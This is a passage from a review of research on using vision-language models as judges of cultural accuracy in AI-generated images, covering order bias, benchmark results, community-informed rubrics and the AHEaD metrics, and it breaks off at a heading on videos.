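A low correlation does not show how much harm a judge would do in practice. Software can generate several pictures and let a model judge decide which one the user gets. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested such judges in October 2026 on 300 prompts from Nayak and colleagues' dataset, each with three or four pictures. The judge picked one picture without seeing the human ratings, and Seo then checked how highly local people had rated it. Seo repeated every test with the pictures in different orders.

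Qwen3-VL-4B, a 2025 model with four billion parameters, chose the first picture in 49% of calls, compared with 28% if it had chosen evenly. Changing the order of the pictures changed its choice for 60% of the prompts. For a prompt asking for a Chilean family eating pastel de choclo, a corn pie, it chose the first picture in all three orders, so the user would have received a picture rated 0, 0.50 or 0.83, depending only on the order.

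The pictures this judge chose had an average human rating of 0.77. Choosing at random would have given 0.73, and always choosing the best available picture would have given 0.93. Even a simple comparison of prompt and picture with CLIP did better than the judge, at 0.80.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from the same family with twice as many parameters, showed almost no preference for the first picture, choosing it in 27% of calls. Its choices averaged 0.83, about halfway between random choice and the best possible result. Picture order still affected its choice for 43% of prompts, so its choices were not consistent either.

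The smaller judge's preference for the first picture has nothing to do with culture and would probably appear with any subject. A researcher who showed the pictures in only one order could easily mistake this defect for ignorance of local norms.

The dataset records the share of raters who reported that an image missed a stated or unstated expectation, so the audit also shows which kinds of fault each judge avoided. Compared with random choice, CLIP's choices lowered the share reporting a missed stated expectation by 11.3 percentage points, but did not lower the share reporting a missed unstated one. Qwen3-VL-4B's choices lowered the shares by 5.6 points for stated expectations and 3.4 points for unstated ones.

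This supports the weak version of the claim in the report's title, since matching pictures to words helped only with what the words mentioned. It also counts against the strong version, because even a small vision-language model with a serious bias towards the first picture avoided some of the faults that matching missed. The same breakdown for the 8B model would have been a better test of how far this ability goes, but Seo did not report it.

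### Judges that agree with one another

Developers often combine several automatic judges and trust the majority, which works only if the judges make different mistakes. Seo paired Qwen3-VL-4B with SmolVLM2, a weaker model that also favoured the pictures shown early. On the 59 prompts where the two models agreed, the pictures they chose had lower human ratings than randomly chosen ones would have had.

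*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a subtler version of this problem. The researchers studied the values that pictures suggest, which are part of what this report calls connotation. Their prompts left those values open. For example, "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom" does not specify whether the teacher dominates the class or listens to the students as equals. The researchers gave 960 such scenarios to six image-generation systems, varying the prompt's language and the country it mentioned.

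All six systems tended to show equality rather than hierarchy and enjoyment rather than restraint. When a prompt set the scene in China instead of the United States, the pictures showed more hierarchy but usually still favoured equality. Lyu and colleagues call this tendency "visual value leakage". The pictures need not contain errors, and a preference for equality may be acceptable in a given classroom. The pattern appears only across many pictures, as with the beards in the Pakistani workshop.

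The researchers scored the pictures using three 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model checked for visible evidence of a value, and the majority decided. The researchers then compared the models' majority with that of human reviewers on 60 pictures. Agreement on whether a picture contained evidence for a value was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The reviewers agreed with one another about equally well, at 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

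The judges erred mostly by missing evidence. The reviewers supported 187 of the judges' 202 positive verdicts, but found evidence in 99 cases where the judges did not. The reviewers had checked evidence proposed by the same three models, which may have biased their answers towards the models'. They came from China, India, the United States and Korea, and did not all know the society in every picture.

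In a second test, automatic judges and people chose which of two pictures expressed a value more strongly, or answered "about the same". Agreement was 0.55 among the automatic judges, 0.30 among the people, and 0.15 between the majority answers of the two groups. A developer who checked only how well the automatic judges agreed with one another would have trusted this measurement the most, even though it was the furthest from people's judgements.

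Local viewers and the judges disagreed mostly about whether the pictures differed enough to matter. The majority answer was "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs among local viewers, but for only 5 among the judges. When local viewers preferred one picture, the judges chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases.

These models were much newer than the GPT-4o that Nayak and colleagues tested, so the difficulty has not disappeared as models have improved. But the task was different, so the results do not show whether the correlation of 0.30 has improved. Nobody appears to have repeated that comparison with the strongest models of late 2026.

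### What happens when a judge gets local knowledge

Standard metrics can also miss a gradual loss of cultural accuracy. *Exposing Blindspots*, by Seo, Choi and colleagues (first released in October 2025), tested image generators and image-editing programs across six countries. Expert reviewers from those countries found that repeated editing made the pictures less faithful to the culture, while the standard metrics stayed flat or even improved. The editing programs tended to change the colours or add generic props instead of making changes that suited the place and period.

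One automatic metric did detect the decline. It answered questions about the picture using information retrieved from a curated collection of cultural knowledge. This suggests that a metric can match local reviewers' judgements more closely when it is given the relevant facts, although this one also differed from the conventional metrics in other ways.

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of cultural context more directly. It includes 10,709 prompts for scenes that look harmless in most of the world but have an insulting, political or otherwise harmful meaning in one of six regions, such as a gesture that is rude only there. Native speakers confirmed that each one was harmful in its region. Another 2,648 prompts describe things that are harmful anywhere.

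The judge, a 2026 model called Qwen3.5-27B, scored the harm from 0 to 10. In one condition, it took the role of an expert on the region and received a general description of the region's history and norms. In the other, it did the same task without a cultural role. The description never included the explanation of the scene being scored.

The average score for the culture-specific scenes was 7.74 with the regional role and 6.92 without it. For the scenes that are harmful anywhere, the difference was −0.02, so the role did not just make the judge harsher in general. The judge still gave fairly high scores without the role, helped by a task that named the type of harm to assess.

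Part of the difference might come from playing an expert rather than from the knowledge itself. To check this, Jang and colleagues kept the East Asian role and changed only the accompanying description. The East Asian description improved the average score slightly, from 7.45 with no description to 7.67, while the European one lowered it to 7.16.

The study is limited as evidence about pictures because the judges read a written breakdown of each scene and did not have to detect the gesture in an image. The dataset also has no matching set of unusual local scenes that native speakers had confirmed as harmless, so a judge that started flagging every local symbol could look more accurate than it was.

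On the East Asian prompts, the regional role also raised other 2026 models' scores. GPT-5.5's average rose by 0.58 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 0.82, while their scores for generally harmful scenes rose by 0.25 and 0.18. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, gained only 0.06. The larger models may have been better at using the description, or the role may have drawn out knowledge they already had. Either way, a score from a judge without cultural context can understate what that model can recognise.

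## Do models lack the norms, and can training supply them?

When a model judge accepts a picture that local people would reject, it may have failed to detect the detail that makes the picture wrong, detected it without connecting it to a norm it has learned, or never learned the norm. Only the last of these is a lack of cultural knowledge, and a low score does not show which one occurred.

Suppose a picture shows a guest in Japan presenting a plate decorated with four koi. The gift would cause offence because "shi", one Japanese word for four, sounds like the word for death. A plate with three koi would be an ordinary present. To spot the error, a judge has to count the fish, realise that the number matters on a gift, and know that four is associated with death in Japan.

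### Pairs of pictures that differ in one detail

The koi plate comes from *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether vision-language models can apply local norms to pictures. It contains 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, including Japan, Kenya, Peru and Vietnam. The pictures in each pair are meant to differ only in the detail that matters, such as the number of fish. For each picture, the model receives the country's name and labels the behaviour as culturally meaningful if it follows a local norm, inappropriate if it breaks one, or neutral if no norm applies. The plate with four koi is inappropriate, and the plate with three is neutral.

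A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. Otherwise, a model that labeled every gift of a plate in Japan offensive would get credit for the picture with four koi without detecting the fish. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 3 chance on each picture, so it gets both right 1 in 9 times, or about 11%.

Guessing scores higher when it favors some labels over others. In 63.7% of the pairs, one picture is meaningful and the other neutral. A model that never answered "inappropriate" and chose between the other two labels with equal probability would get a quarter of those pairs right, or 16% of the whole test.

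Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 21 models, at 25.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, while the older GPT-4o got 16.3%, about the same as flipping a coin. Nobody appears to have published results on this test for the newer models of late 2026. Most models did worse than their own average on Kenya and India and better on Brazil and France. But 15 of the 21 also did worse than average on the United States, so a shortage of material about a country can't fully explain the low scores.

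The norms came from three existing collections of written descriptions. Yerukola and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard norms that a picture could not show clearly. For example, they dropped the norm that the bride's family gives a Japanese tea set, because a viewer cannot see which family the gift is from. They then made most of the pictures with image generators and found the rest on the web. Three people from the relevant country judged each pair of pictures, and 38.6% of the annotations passed the quality checks. The checks removed pairs if a picture did not match its description, if no label had a majority, or if the two pictures concerned different norms.

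Low scores on this test are therefore not evidence about tacit knowledge, because someone had already stated each of these norms in a sentence. The test also leaves out many situations in which the right behaviour depends on how people are related. A majority of three people decided each label, so some local people would disagree with some of the labels. An ordinary Japanese or Kenyan viewer would therefore probably score below 100%, and without such viewers' scores for comparison, it is hard to say how far behind the models are.

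### Adding a description, then removing the picture

To find out where the models went wrong, Yerukola and colleagues ran the test twice more. They first gave each model the picture and the text they had used to generate or find it, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice". Then they gave it only the text. The table shows the share of pairs that four of the models got right.

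| Model | Picture only | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 23.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.6% | 28.1% | 40.2% |

A description of the plate would include the four koi but not that four is unlucky, so the descriptions did not supply GPT-5.2 with knowledge of norms. For about 15 of every 100 pairs, the model seems to have already had enough knowledge to give the right labels but, without the descriptions, failed to detect or use something in the picture.

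The further rise without the pictures is more surprising, since the models had the same words as before and less information overall. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that models are poor at linking culturally specific images to the corresponding text, so that the picture interferes with what they know. If so, the models would be failing to connect a detail to a norm. Some pictures may also have matched their descriptions poorly or contained other things that distracted the models.

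Even when given only the text, GPT-5.2 got more than half the pairs wrong. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that the hardest barrier is judging whether behaviour is appropriate, and they attribute this to missing cultural knowledge. That is plausible, but some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Most pairs contrast meaningful behaviour with neutral behaviour, such as giving a red envelope rather than a yellow one. A model that confuses those two labels may still be able to identify what would offend people.

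Yerukola and colleagues warn that the extra tests do not separate the causes cleanly and that the results with descriptions are generous upper bounds. One difficulty is that a short description also directs the model's attention, because it leaves out most of what a picture of the plate may include, such as a table, other guests and wrapping paper. The same doubt applies to the note that helped GPT-4o with anachronisms.

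Somebody checking a poster mostly needs the model to notice inappropriate behaviour. Yerukola and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.2 scored 17.9 when shown the pictures and 56.5 when given only the descriptions, so it must have known many norms that it failed to apply to pictures. Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.8 with the pictures and 70.4 with the descriptions. The two models had similar results on pairs, but Gemini would be much better for finding offensive pictures.

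### Knowing a thing by name but not by sight

The same gap appears with objects. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,090 dishes, instruments, festivals and other cultural concepts. GPT-5.2 produced an acceptable short description of 90.5% of them from the name alone, but scored 44.6 out of 100 when it had to identify them in pictures. A model may have learned from text that the nadaswaram is a wooden wind instrument with a flaring bell and still not recognise one in a picture.

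The comparison somewhat favors description over recognition from pictures, because describing a thing in general terms is easier than coming up with a rare name. But larger models did not close the gap. Between the smallest and largest versions of Google's Gemma 3, the description score rose by about 29 points and the recognition score by only 11. For Qwen3-VL, the description score rose by 21 points and the recognition score by less than 2.

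Nikandrou and colleagues also tried to repair individual failures by changing a few of a model's internal numbers. This usually taught the model to name the object in a picture, but it often still could not answer other questions about the object from the picture, such as where people play a pictured instrument at weddings. The model had learned to match the image to a name without linking the image to what it knew about the object by that name.

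*Tanawpamana* (2026) reports a similar pattern for heritage sites in the Philippines, where models retrieved geographical facts more reliably from a site's name than from its picture. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) isolates questions about Asian cultures that a model answered correctly in text but got wrong when they came with an image. In some of these cases the model had recognised what the image showed, so a failure of recognition cannot explain the error.

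### Why another test gave 92.5%

A March 2026 study from the University of Otago had a much more encouraging result. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) found that GPT-4o correctly answered 92.5% of questions about norms in pictures. The same model got 16.3% of the pairs right in NormViz.

Scoring in pairs explains little of the difference. A model that gets 92.5% of single answers right would get both answers in a pair right about 86% of the time, since 0.925 × 0.925 ≈ 0.86. Most of the difference must come from the tasks themselves.

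The Otago study used five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. GPT-4o wrote six short stories about each norm and turned them into four-panel comic strips. A character follows the norm in some stories and breaks it in others. In four of the six, another character praises, advises or scolds that character. The models answered eight questions about each strip, such as what the norm was, whether anyone had broken it and whether anyone had scolded the offender. Two of the researchers had agreed on the correct answers.

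These norms are familiar in many countries, and people have written about them at length. The strips also show other people's disapproval, which photographs usually lack. If a bystander is shouting at a man who has dropped a cup, a model does not need to know beforehand that littering is wrong. Half of the questions ask only about such reactions. Six of the eight questions are yes-or-no questions. According to the researchers' plan of the stories, the right answer is "no" to 25 of the 36 yes-or-no questions about each norm, so a model that always answered "no" would get 69% of them right.

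The result is still evidence that vision-language models can recognise a breach of a norm in a picture. The five models averaged 84% on the strips and 95% on the written stories, so they too did better with text. They had the most trouble when one character punished others for letting an offence pass. Chowdhury and colleagues left norms specific to one culture for future work.

Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) also report a high score in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, which tested models on people's feelings, beliefs and breaches of norms in pictures from many cultures. Accuracy reached 93.88%, but they warn that models may simply have preferred answers that sounded positive. Questions about mistaken beliefs were harder for every model. A model that prefers positive answers would be particularly bad at finding cultural errors, since it would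 tend to judge that everyone in a picture was behaving well.

### From description to interpretation

Choosing a label takes less interpretation than explaining what a picture means. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates what 15 models wrote about 294 works of art from Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian traditions. The models had to cover five levels: what is visible, the artist's technique, symbolism, historical context and ideas about beauty. The early levels resemble thin description and the later ones thick description. For a farewell scene by the Ming-dynasty painter Shen Zhou, one model offered generic praise, while an expert identified the brushwork and explained the conventions behind it.

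Claude Opus 4.5 compared each critique with an expert's and scored it from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Yu and colleagues report that the models' understanding declined from description to interpretation. The 15 models averaged about 4.0 for how much of the five levels their critiques covered and 3.6 for depth of interpretation. Coverage includes the deeper levels too, so it doesn't measure description alone.

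The drop also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-VL2 scored 3.50 for coverage and 2.64 for depth, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.49 and 4.38. If programs that learn from patterns were incapable of interpretation, the better models' scores should have dropped as sharply as those of the weaker ones.

The scores depend heavily on the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the 15 models. When the researchers added GPT-5 as a second judge, the two disagreed so much that averaging their scores made no sense. Human experts also agreed less about interpretation and accuracy than about coverage and writing. Interpretation is therefore difficult partly because experts agree less about what a good interpretation is.

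Thirteen of the 15 models scored higher on Western art. An earlier study of fire in pictures, *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2025), found a related bias with more serious consequences. The models it tested identified well-known Western fire festivals but often gave other traditions vague labels. They also sometimes mistook emergencies for celebrations, where the flames may look much the same, as a wink and a twitch do.

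### Knowledge that generators leave unused

Image generators can also fail to use what they have learned. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied two generators, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, that accept prompts in many languages. A prompt such as "a traditional building" in Turkish often produced one with nothing Turkish about it. When asked which of 15 cultures each picture showed, vision-language models named the intended one for 23% of AltDiffusion's pictures and 22% of PEA-Diffusion's. When the prompt named the culture, the figures rose to 44% and 36%.

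The generators could therefore draw many things that they left out when the prompt did not ask for them. Shi and colleagues looked for the source of this ability in the text-processing part of each generator and found a few units that responded strongly to words for cultures. Switching off these units in PEA-Diffusion cut the figure for prompts that named the culture from 36% to 8%, while switching off the same number of random units only lowered it to 33%. Strengthening the units raised the figure for plain prompts from 22% to 34% without further training. They describe their explanation as a hypothesis supported by several kinds of evidence.

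Shi and colleagues' measure rewards pictures for being recognisable, whether or not they are right. The Irish birthday party full of shamrocks would score very well on it. Strengthening the cultural units might make some errors worse, for example by adding more embroidery to an already ornate shalwar kameez. Experts did remove stereotypes from the reference images, but the test checks only which culture a picture shows. It is good evidence that generators have learned what Irish things look like, but it provides no evidence that they have learned when Irish people use them.

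### Learning from people's preferences

Training could help with any of the three failures. The simplest approach is to show a model which pictures local people preferred and let it work out why. The small model that Chang and Chen trained on pairs of rated pictures worked this way. It is a reward model, which gives each picture a single number that developers could later use to train an image generator. Training pushes the score of the preferred picture in each pair above the other's by minimising this quantity:

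L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred picture and r₂ the score of the other. The trained model gave two pictures of children playing taiko drums at a Japanese festival scores of 1.14 and 0.44. The difference is 0.70, so σ is about 0.67 and L is 0.40. If the scores had been reversed, L would have been 1.10, and training would have pushed them further towards the right order.

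Nobody ever tells the model a norm, so it learns almost entirely from patterns. The trained model chose the picture that local people preferred in 83.5% of pairs. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text, did so in only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than chance.

Chang and Chen also tested how much individual parts of their system contributed. Accuracy fell to 77.4% when they left the component that converts images into a form the language model can use unchanged during training. This suggests that some of the benefit came from connecting images to language better. Accuracy fell further, to 74.7%, when they removed a fixed instruction to consider family life, greetings, dining, religion and festivals. The instruction contains no norms, and they removed it only after training, so the model may have done worse simply because its input was unfamiliar.

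It is also unclear how much of what the model learned was cultural. A rater rejected the lower-scoring taiko picture because the drum looked unnatural and the sticks did not hit it. Chang and Chen count this as a breach of an unstated cultural expectation, but a drumstick that misses the drum would be an error in any culture. Training a similar small model as a judge, without any focus on culture, had already brought its judgments closer to those of local raters. Chang and Chen have not yet tested whether a generator trained with their scores makes better pictures.

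### Training on other norms

A stricter test is whether training helps a model with norms missing from its training data. Yerukola and colleagues took norms from CANDLE, a large collection of statements about cultures from web pages, and used GPT-4o to remove any that matched a norm in their test. One of the researchers checked 50 of these decisions by hand and found two mistakes, both of which had removed norms unnecessarily. The team used Stable Diffusion 3 to make pictures of people following or breaking the remaining norms, along with neutral versions, and GPT-4o to write explanations of what the pictures showed and whether the behaviour was appropriate.

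After training on about 64,000 of these pictures, Qwen3-VL-4B got 27.7% of the test pairs right, up from 14.9%, which put it ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 19.6% to 26.7%. The smaller model's F1 score for inappropriate behaviour also improved, from 12.1 to 29.8. Its largest gains, of 15 to 25 points, were in southern Asia, south-eastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but its result for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

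This is direct evidence that learning from examples helps with social judgements, including those about norms absent from the examples. It fits the argument that a learner can work out cases nobody has told it about. But the trained models still failed on more than 70% of the pairs, and Yerukola and colleagues trained only models from the Qwen family.

Some of the gain may also have come from learning how often each label appears in the test. The 27.7% figure comes from the most successful of several training mixtures, in which the three labels appeared in roughly the same proportions as in the test. The smaller model hardly improved at recognising meaningful behaviour, but its F1 score for neutral behaviour rose from 41.3 to 62.6. A model that had labelled too much behaviour as culturally meaningful could improve considerably just by answering "neutral" more often.

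A further experiment strengthens this suspicion. Yerukola and colleagues trained the same two models on new pictures of the norms used in the test. With a smaller training set and equal numbers of each label, the 4B model reached 23.9%, compared with 23.2% after training on other norms. The larger model reached 26.7%, compared with 24.5%. If the main problem had been a lack of information about these particular norms, training on them should have helped much more. Yerukola and colleagues infer that something other than a lack of information about norms held this training back.

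That is hard to reconcile with their earlier conclusion that missing cultural knowledge is the deepest barrier. Both could be true if generated pictures are a poor way to teach a norm. No human checked the training pictures, and image generators often draw the wrong number of objects. A model trained on twenty pictures meant to show an unlucky plate of four fish, some with three fish and some with five, might never learn that the number four was the problem.

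## Can local knowledge be written into rubrics that a machine applies?

If generated pictures are a poor way to teach a model that four koi on a gift plate are unlucky, a developer could instead write the norm into the judge's instructions: "The plate must not show exactly four fish." The judge would then only have to count fish, which requires no knowledge of Japanese gifts. A rubric is a list of such criteria, each answered yes or no.

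Rubrics might work because people can often state a norm once they see a picture that breaks it, as they did in the South Asian workshops. Someone could collect these norms, turn each into a criterion about something visible, and give the list to a vision-language model. Local people would only have to supply the knowledge once for the model to apply it to thousands of pictures. General advice to consider unstated details barely improved GPT-4o's scores in Nayak and colleagues' study, but a rubric would list the specific details to check.

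### Three steps from an idea to a score

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They followed a framework for measurement that Hanna Wallach and colleagues had adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has three steps:

- Systematisation turns a vague idea, such as whether a picture is culturally appropriate, into an explicit definition.
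- Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, which in this case was a model with a rubric and instructions.
- Application is the use of the instrument to score actual pictures.

Keeping the steps separate lets people with no technical training decide what should count as a good picture, whereas most evaluations involve them only at the end, as raters. The separation also helps locate failures. Even a judge that counts perfectly will accept the plate if nobody wrote the unlucky number into the definition. If the definition is right but the judge counts three fish where there are four, the instrument is at fault.

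### Workshops on six objects

Between December 2024 and April 2025, Johnson and colleagues held online workshops of about an hour with 27 people. Ten were blind or had low vision and lived in the UK, while nine came from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, neighbouring states in southern India. For each community, members of the research team who belonged to it chose two objects.

The British participants discussed the guide cane, which its user holds diagonally across the body to find obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes by touch. The objects for Tamil Nadu were the mridangam, a drum, and pallanguzhi, a board game with rows of pits and shells or seeds as counters. The objects for Kerala were the kasavu saree, an off-white saree with a gold border, and the chundan vallam, a long racing boat.

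The facilitators showed participants generated pictures and some real photographs, and asked whether each could represent the object to the public and why. Participants then listed the features that mattered most. Blind participants heard a description of each picture, and nearly all had brought a sighted friend or relative to discuss it with. The researchers used the answers to write six rubrics with 48 criteria in total. A picture is acceptable only if it meets every criterion for its object.

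The rubric for a guide cane requires some white on the body, a tip at the bottom and a handle that does not curve. It also rules out wooden walking sticks. Participants wanted this distinction because most people who use walking sticks are sighted, and a picture that confused the two failed to show what was distinctive about blind people's lives. A model judging the image can check whether a handle curves without understanding this reason, because the participants have already done the thick interpretation.

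Johnson and colleagues tested the rubrics by hand on the pictures from the workshops. The verdicts matched the majority of participants for 90% of the pictures of the British objects and 83% of the pictures of the Indian objects. High agreement is unsurprising because the researchers had written the rubrics from comments on these same pictures. The rubrics were also stricter than the participants for five of the six objects. All 16 pictures of the mridangam failed its rubric, including two that most participants had accepted.

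### Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rubric for each object from a short prompt such as "A photo of a guide cane". The rubric for the braille notetaker required "a screen or output display for visual feedback", but many notetakers have no screen because their users could not see one. The guide cane rubric required a red band, although British participants explained that red often means the user is deaf as well as blind. The rubric for the Kerala boat called for decorations such as colourful flags, where participants wanted a plain bow. The mridangam rubric left out the black disc in the middle of each drumhead, which is essential to the sound.

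GPT-4o may have been filling gaps with features common to similar things, since most electronic devices have screens and many festival boats carry flags. It did much better on the kasavu saree, although its rubric allowed silk and the participants insisted on cotton.

These mistakes show that a model's own rubric can be wrong about basic facts, but not how much harm that does. The researchers compared the rubrics by reading them and did not test whether GPT-4o's were worse than their own at predicting participants' verdicts. They also took only one rubric per object from a 2024 model, and a current model might not make mistakes such as giving a notetaker a screen.

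### Why 78 to 88% agreement is less than it seems

Johnson and colleagues then generated 300 new pictures, 50 of each object, with five text-to-image models. For each object, the researcher who had run the workshops labelled the pictures using the rubric. GPT-4o applied the same rubric to each picture five times. Its overall verdict matched the researcher's for 78% to 88% of pictures, depending on the object.

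However, few of the pictures were acceptable. Only 4 of the 50 notetaker pictures met the whole rubric, so a judge that rejected every picture would have been correct on 46 of the 50, or 92%, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The table gives the same comparison for every object.

| Object | Acceptable pictures out of 50 | Agreement if a judge rejects everything | GPT-4o's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
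| Guide cane | 20 | 60% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 4 | 92% | 82% |
| Pallanguzhi | 9 | 82% | 78% |
| Mridangam | 5 | 90% | 84% |
| Kasavu saree | 6 | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan vallam | 0 | 100% | 83% |

Rejecting every picture would be more accurate than GPT-4o on four objects, equally accurate on the saree, and less accurate only on the guide cane. It would be right on 256 of the 300 pictures, or 85%, while GPT-4o averaged about 83%.

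GPT-4o could still partly distinguish good pictures from bad ones. For canes, notetakers, drums and sarees, it accepted 65% to 87% of the good pictures and rejected 83% to 88% of the bad ones. The average of those two rates ranged from 74% for notetakers to about 88% for sarees, compared with 50% for a judge that rejects everything.

Pallanguzhi was the exception, because GPT-4o accepted only 22% of the good pictures. The likely reason is a single criterion, under which the counters can be cowrie shells or tamarind seeds. The same nine pictures met this criterion and the whole rubric, and GPT-4o recognised the shells or seeds in them only 27% of the time.

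Whether a judge like GPT-4o is good enough depends on what it is used for. It approved about ten of the 50 pictures of notetakers, and only about a quarter of those were acceptable, so a charity that published every picture GPT-4o approved would publish about three bad ones for every good one.

The agreement figures would also change as generators improve. GPT Image-1, the newest of the five generators, got eight of its ten pallanguzhi boards right. If GPT-4o kept making errors at the same rates on a set in which 80% of the boards were acceptable, its agreement would be:

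0.80 × 0.22 + 0.20 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36

The judge would be exactly as good as before, but its agreement would have dropped from 78% to 36%.

### A judge that knows the rule and misses the breach

GPT-4o judged some criteria much less accurately than others. It agreed with the researcher on whether a cane had white sections in 98% of pictures, but on whether the braille was valid (dots in cells of two columns and three or four rows) in only 39%. The researcher found valid braille in 10% of the pictures and GPT-4o found it in 66%. GPT-4o also saw the mridangam's leather straps in 88% of pictures, while the researcher saw them properly drawn in 32%.

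Some criteria were hard for anyone to judge from a picture, such as whether a drumhead was goat, cow or buffalo skin. GPT-4o seemed to do well on others only because nearly every picture met them. It agreed with the researcher on 83% of pictures about whether the pits in a pallanguzhi board were circular and evenly spaced, but it missed all seven boards that failed this criterion.

Ignorance of local norms cannot explain these mistakes, because the rubric included those norms. The remaining problem was difficulty perceiving visual details, which had also held models back on pictures like the koi one. For example, a judge given a description of valid braille still has to make out the dots in the image.

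Objects shown alone also leave little room for social incoherence. The racing boat is the closest the study comes to a scene. Its crew should sit in pairs, face the stern and dress alike, typically bare-chested with a white cloth around the waist. In nine pictures the crew did not sit in pairs, and in eleven they faced the wrong way. GPT-4o missed all of these errors. An empty boat automatically meets every criterion about the crew. Johnson and colleagues leave rubrics for realistic scenes to later work.

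### Lists of what belongs in an activity

*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) evaluates scenes of social activities. Its collection, CULTIVate, has more than 19,000 generated pictures of 576 activities in 16 countries, including greetings, dances, meals, weddings and funerals. Holding workshops on all 576 activities would have taken a huge amount of work, so the researchers had language models write the criteria.

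In the first step of the AHEaD method, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each generate descriptors for every activity and country. Each model gives up to ten short descriptors under each of five headings: background, clothing, objects, interaction, and the arrangement of people and things. GPT-4o then removes duplicates and errors from the combined list, but it is not allowed to add anything. Neither model is given any images.

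A vision-language model, usually InternVL3, describes the generated picture under the same five headings. A program turns every descriptor into a vector and counts two descriptors as a match if their vectors are similar enough. The first two of the method's four scores follow from the matches:

Alignment = expected descriptors found in the picture / all expected descriptors

Hallucination = descriptors of the picture that match nothing expected / all descriptors of the picture

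Exaggeration uses a separate list of stereotypes that a language model proposes, such as sombreros for Mexico or the Eiffel Tower for France. The program measures how strongly the generated picture matches each stereotype, subtracts the average for real photographs of the activity, and keeps the largest excess. Diversity measures how evenly a set of pictures from one prompt covers the expected descriptors. It is a property of the set, so the researchers leave it out of their combined score for faithfulness:

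Faithfulness = (alignment + (1 − hallucination) + (1 − exaggeration)) / 3

Suppose the list for a meal at home in Iran has ten descriptors and a picture shows four of them. InternVL3 finds eight things in the picture, four of which match the list, and exaggeration is 0.10. Alignment is then 4/10 = 0.40, hallucination is 4/8 = 0.50, and faithfulness is (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.60. In practice, the program calculates alignment and hallucination under each heading, then averages each score across the headings.

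The hallucination score addresses Kasaei and Rohban's complaint that evaluations don't account for what a generator adds. One prompt asked for "elephant ant man", an Indonesian game like rock-paper-scissors, and the generated picture contained elephants. The elephants raised the picture's CLIPScore because the prompt mentioned one. In AHEaD they count against the picture, because people play the game with their hands and nothing on the list resembles an elephant.

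AHEaD would probably flag a boat at a gurdwara, but it would also flag a ceiling fan if nobody had listed one. The average hallucination score was between 46% and 63%, depending on the generator and group of countries. People rated how incorrect the pictures were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were only a little above 2, so much of what the method counts as hallucination is probably harmless.

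A more serious problem for detecting social incoherence is that alignment can reward a picture for including more items from the list, even when they don't belong together. An Iranian family may eat at a table or around a sofreh, a cloth spread on the floor, and a good list includes both. An accurate picture of one ordinary meal can show only one of them, so it loses marks. A muddled picture with both a laid table and a laid sofreh could score higher, because the list records what may appear in the scene but not which things go together.

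### How well the lists predict people's ratings

Malakouti and colleagues recruited people from 11 countries to rate how well pictures showed activities in their own country, with two people rating each picture. The table gives Spearman correlations with those ratings.

| Source of the score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL judging the picture directly | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the written lists | 0.42 |
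| InternVL3 judging the picture directly | 0.20 |
| InternVL3 with the written lists | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o judging the picture directly | 0.48 |
| Another person from the country | 0.58 |

The lists helped both small models considerably. Most of the benefit came from checking for expected things. With InternVL3, this alignment check alone reached 0.41, and adding the penalties for hallucination and exaggeration raised it to 0.47.

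But GPT-4o did just as well with no list. It had also helped write the lists and had edited all of them, so the small models may have been using GPT-4o's knowledge in written form. That is useful to anyone who wants a cheap judge, but it is little evidence that a list can give a model local knowledge that GPT-4o lacks.

Local raters in seven countries later checked the lists. They marked 90% of the descriptors as correct, and only 26 of the 378 raters reported that anything was missing. The 90% figure is good evidence that language models can describe an ordinary scene. The low number of reported omissions is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because people are bad at noticing what a list omits. For example, someone reading a sensible description of worship at a gurdwara probably wouldn't object that it failed to prohibit boats.

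### Questions about behaviour in videos

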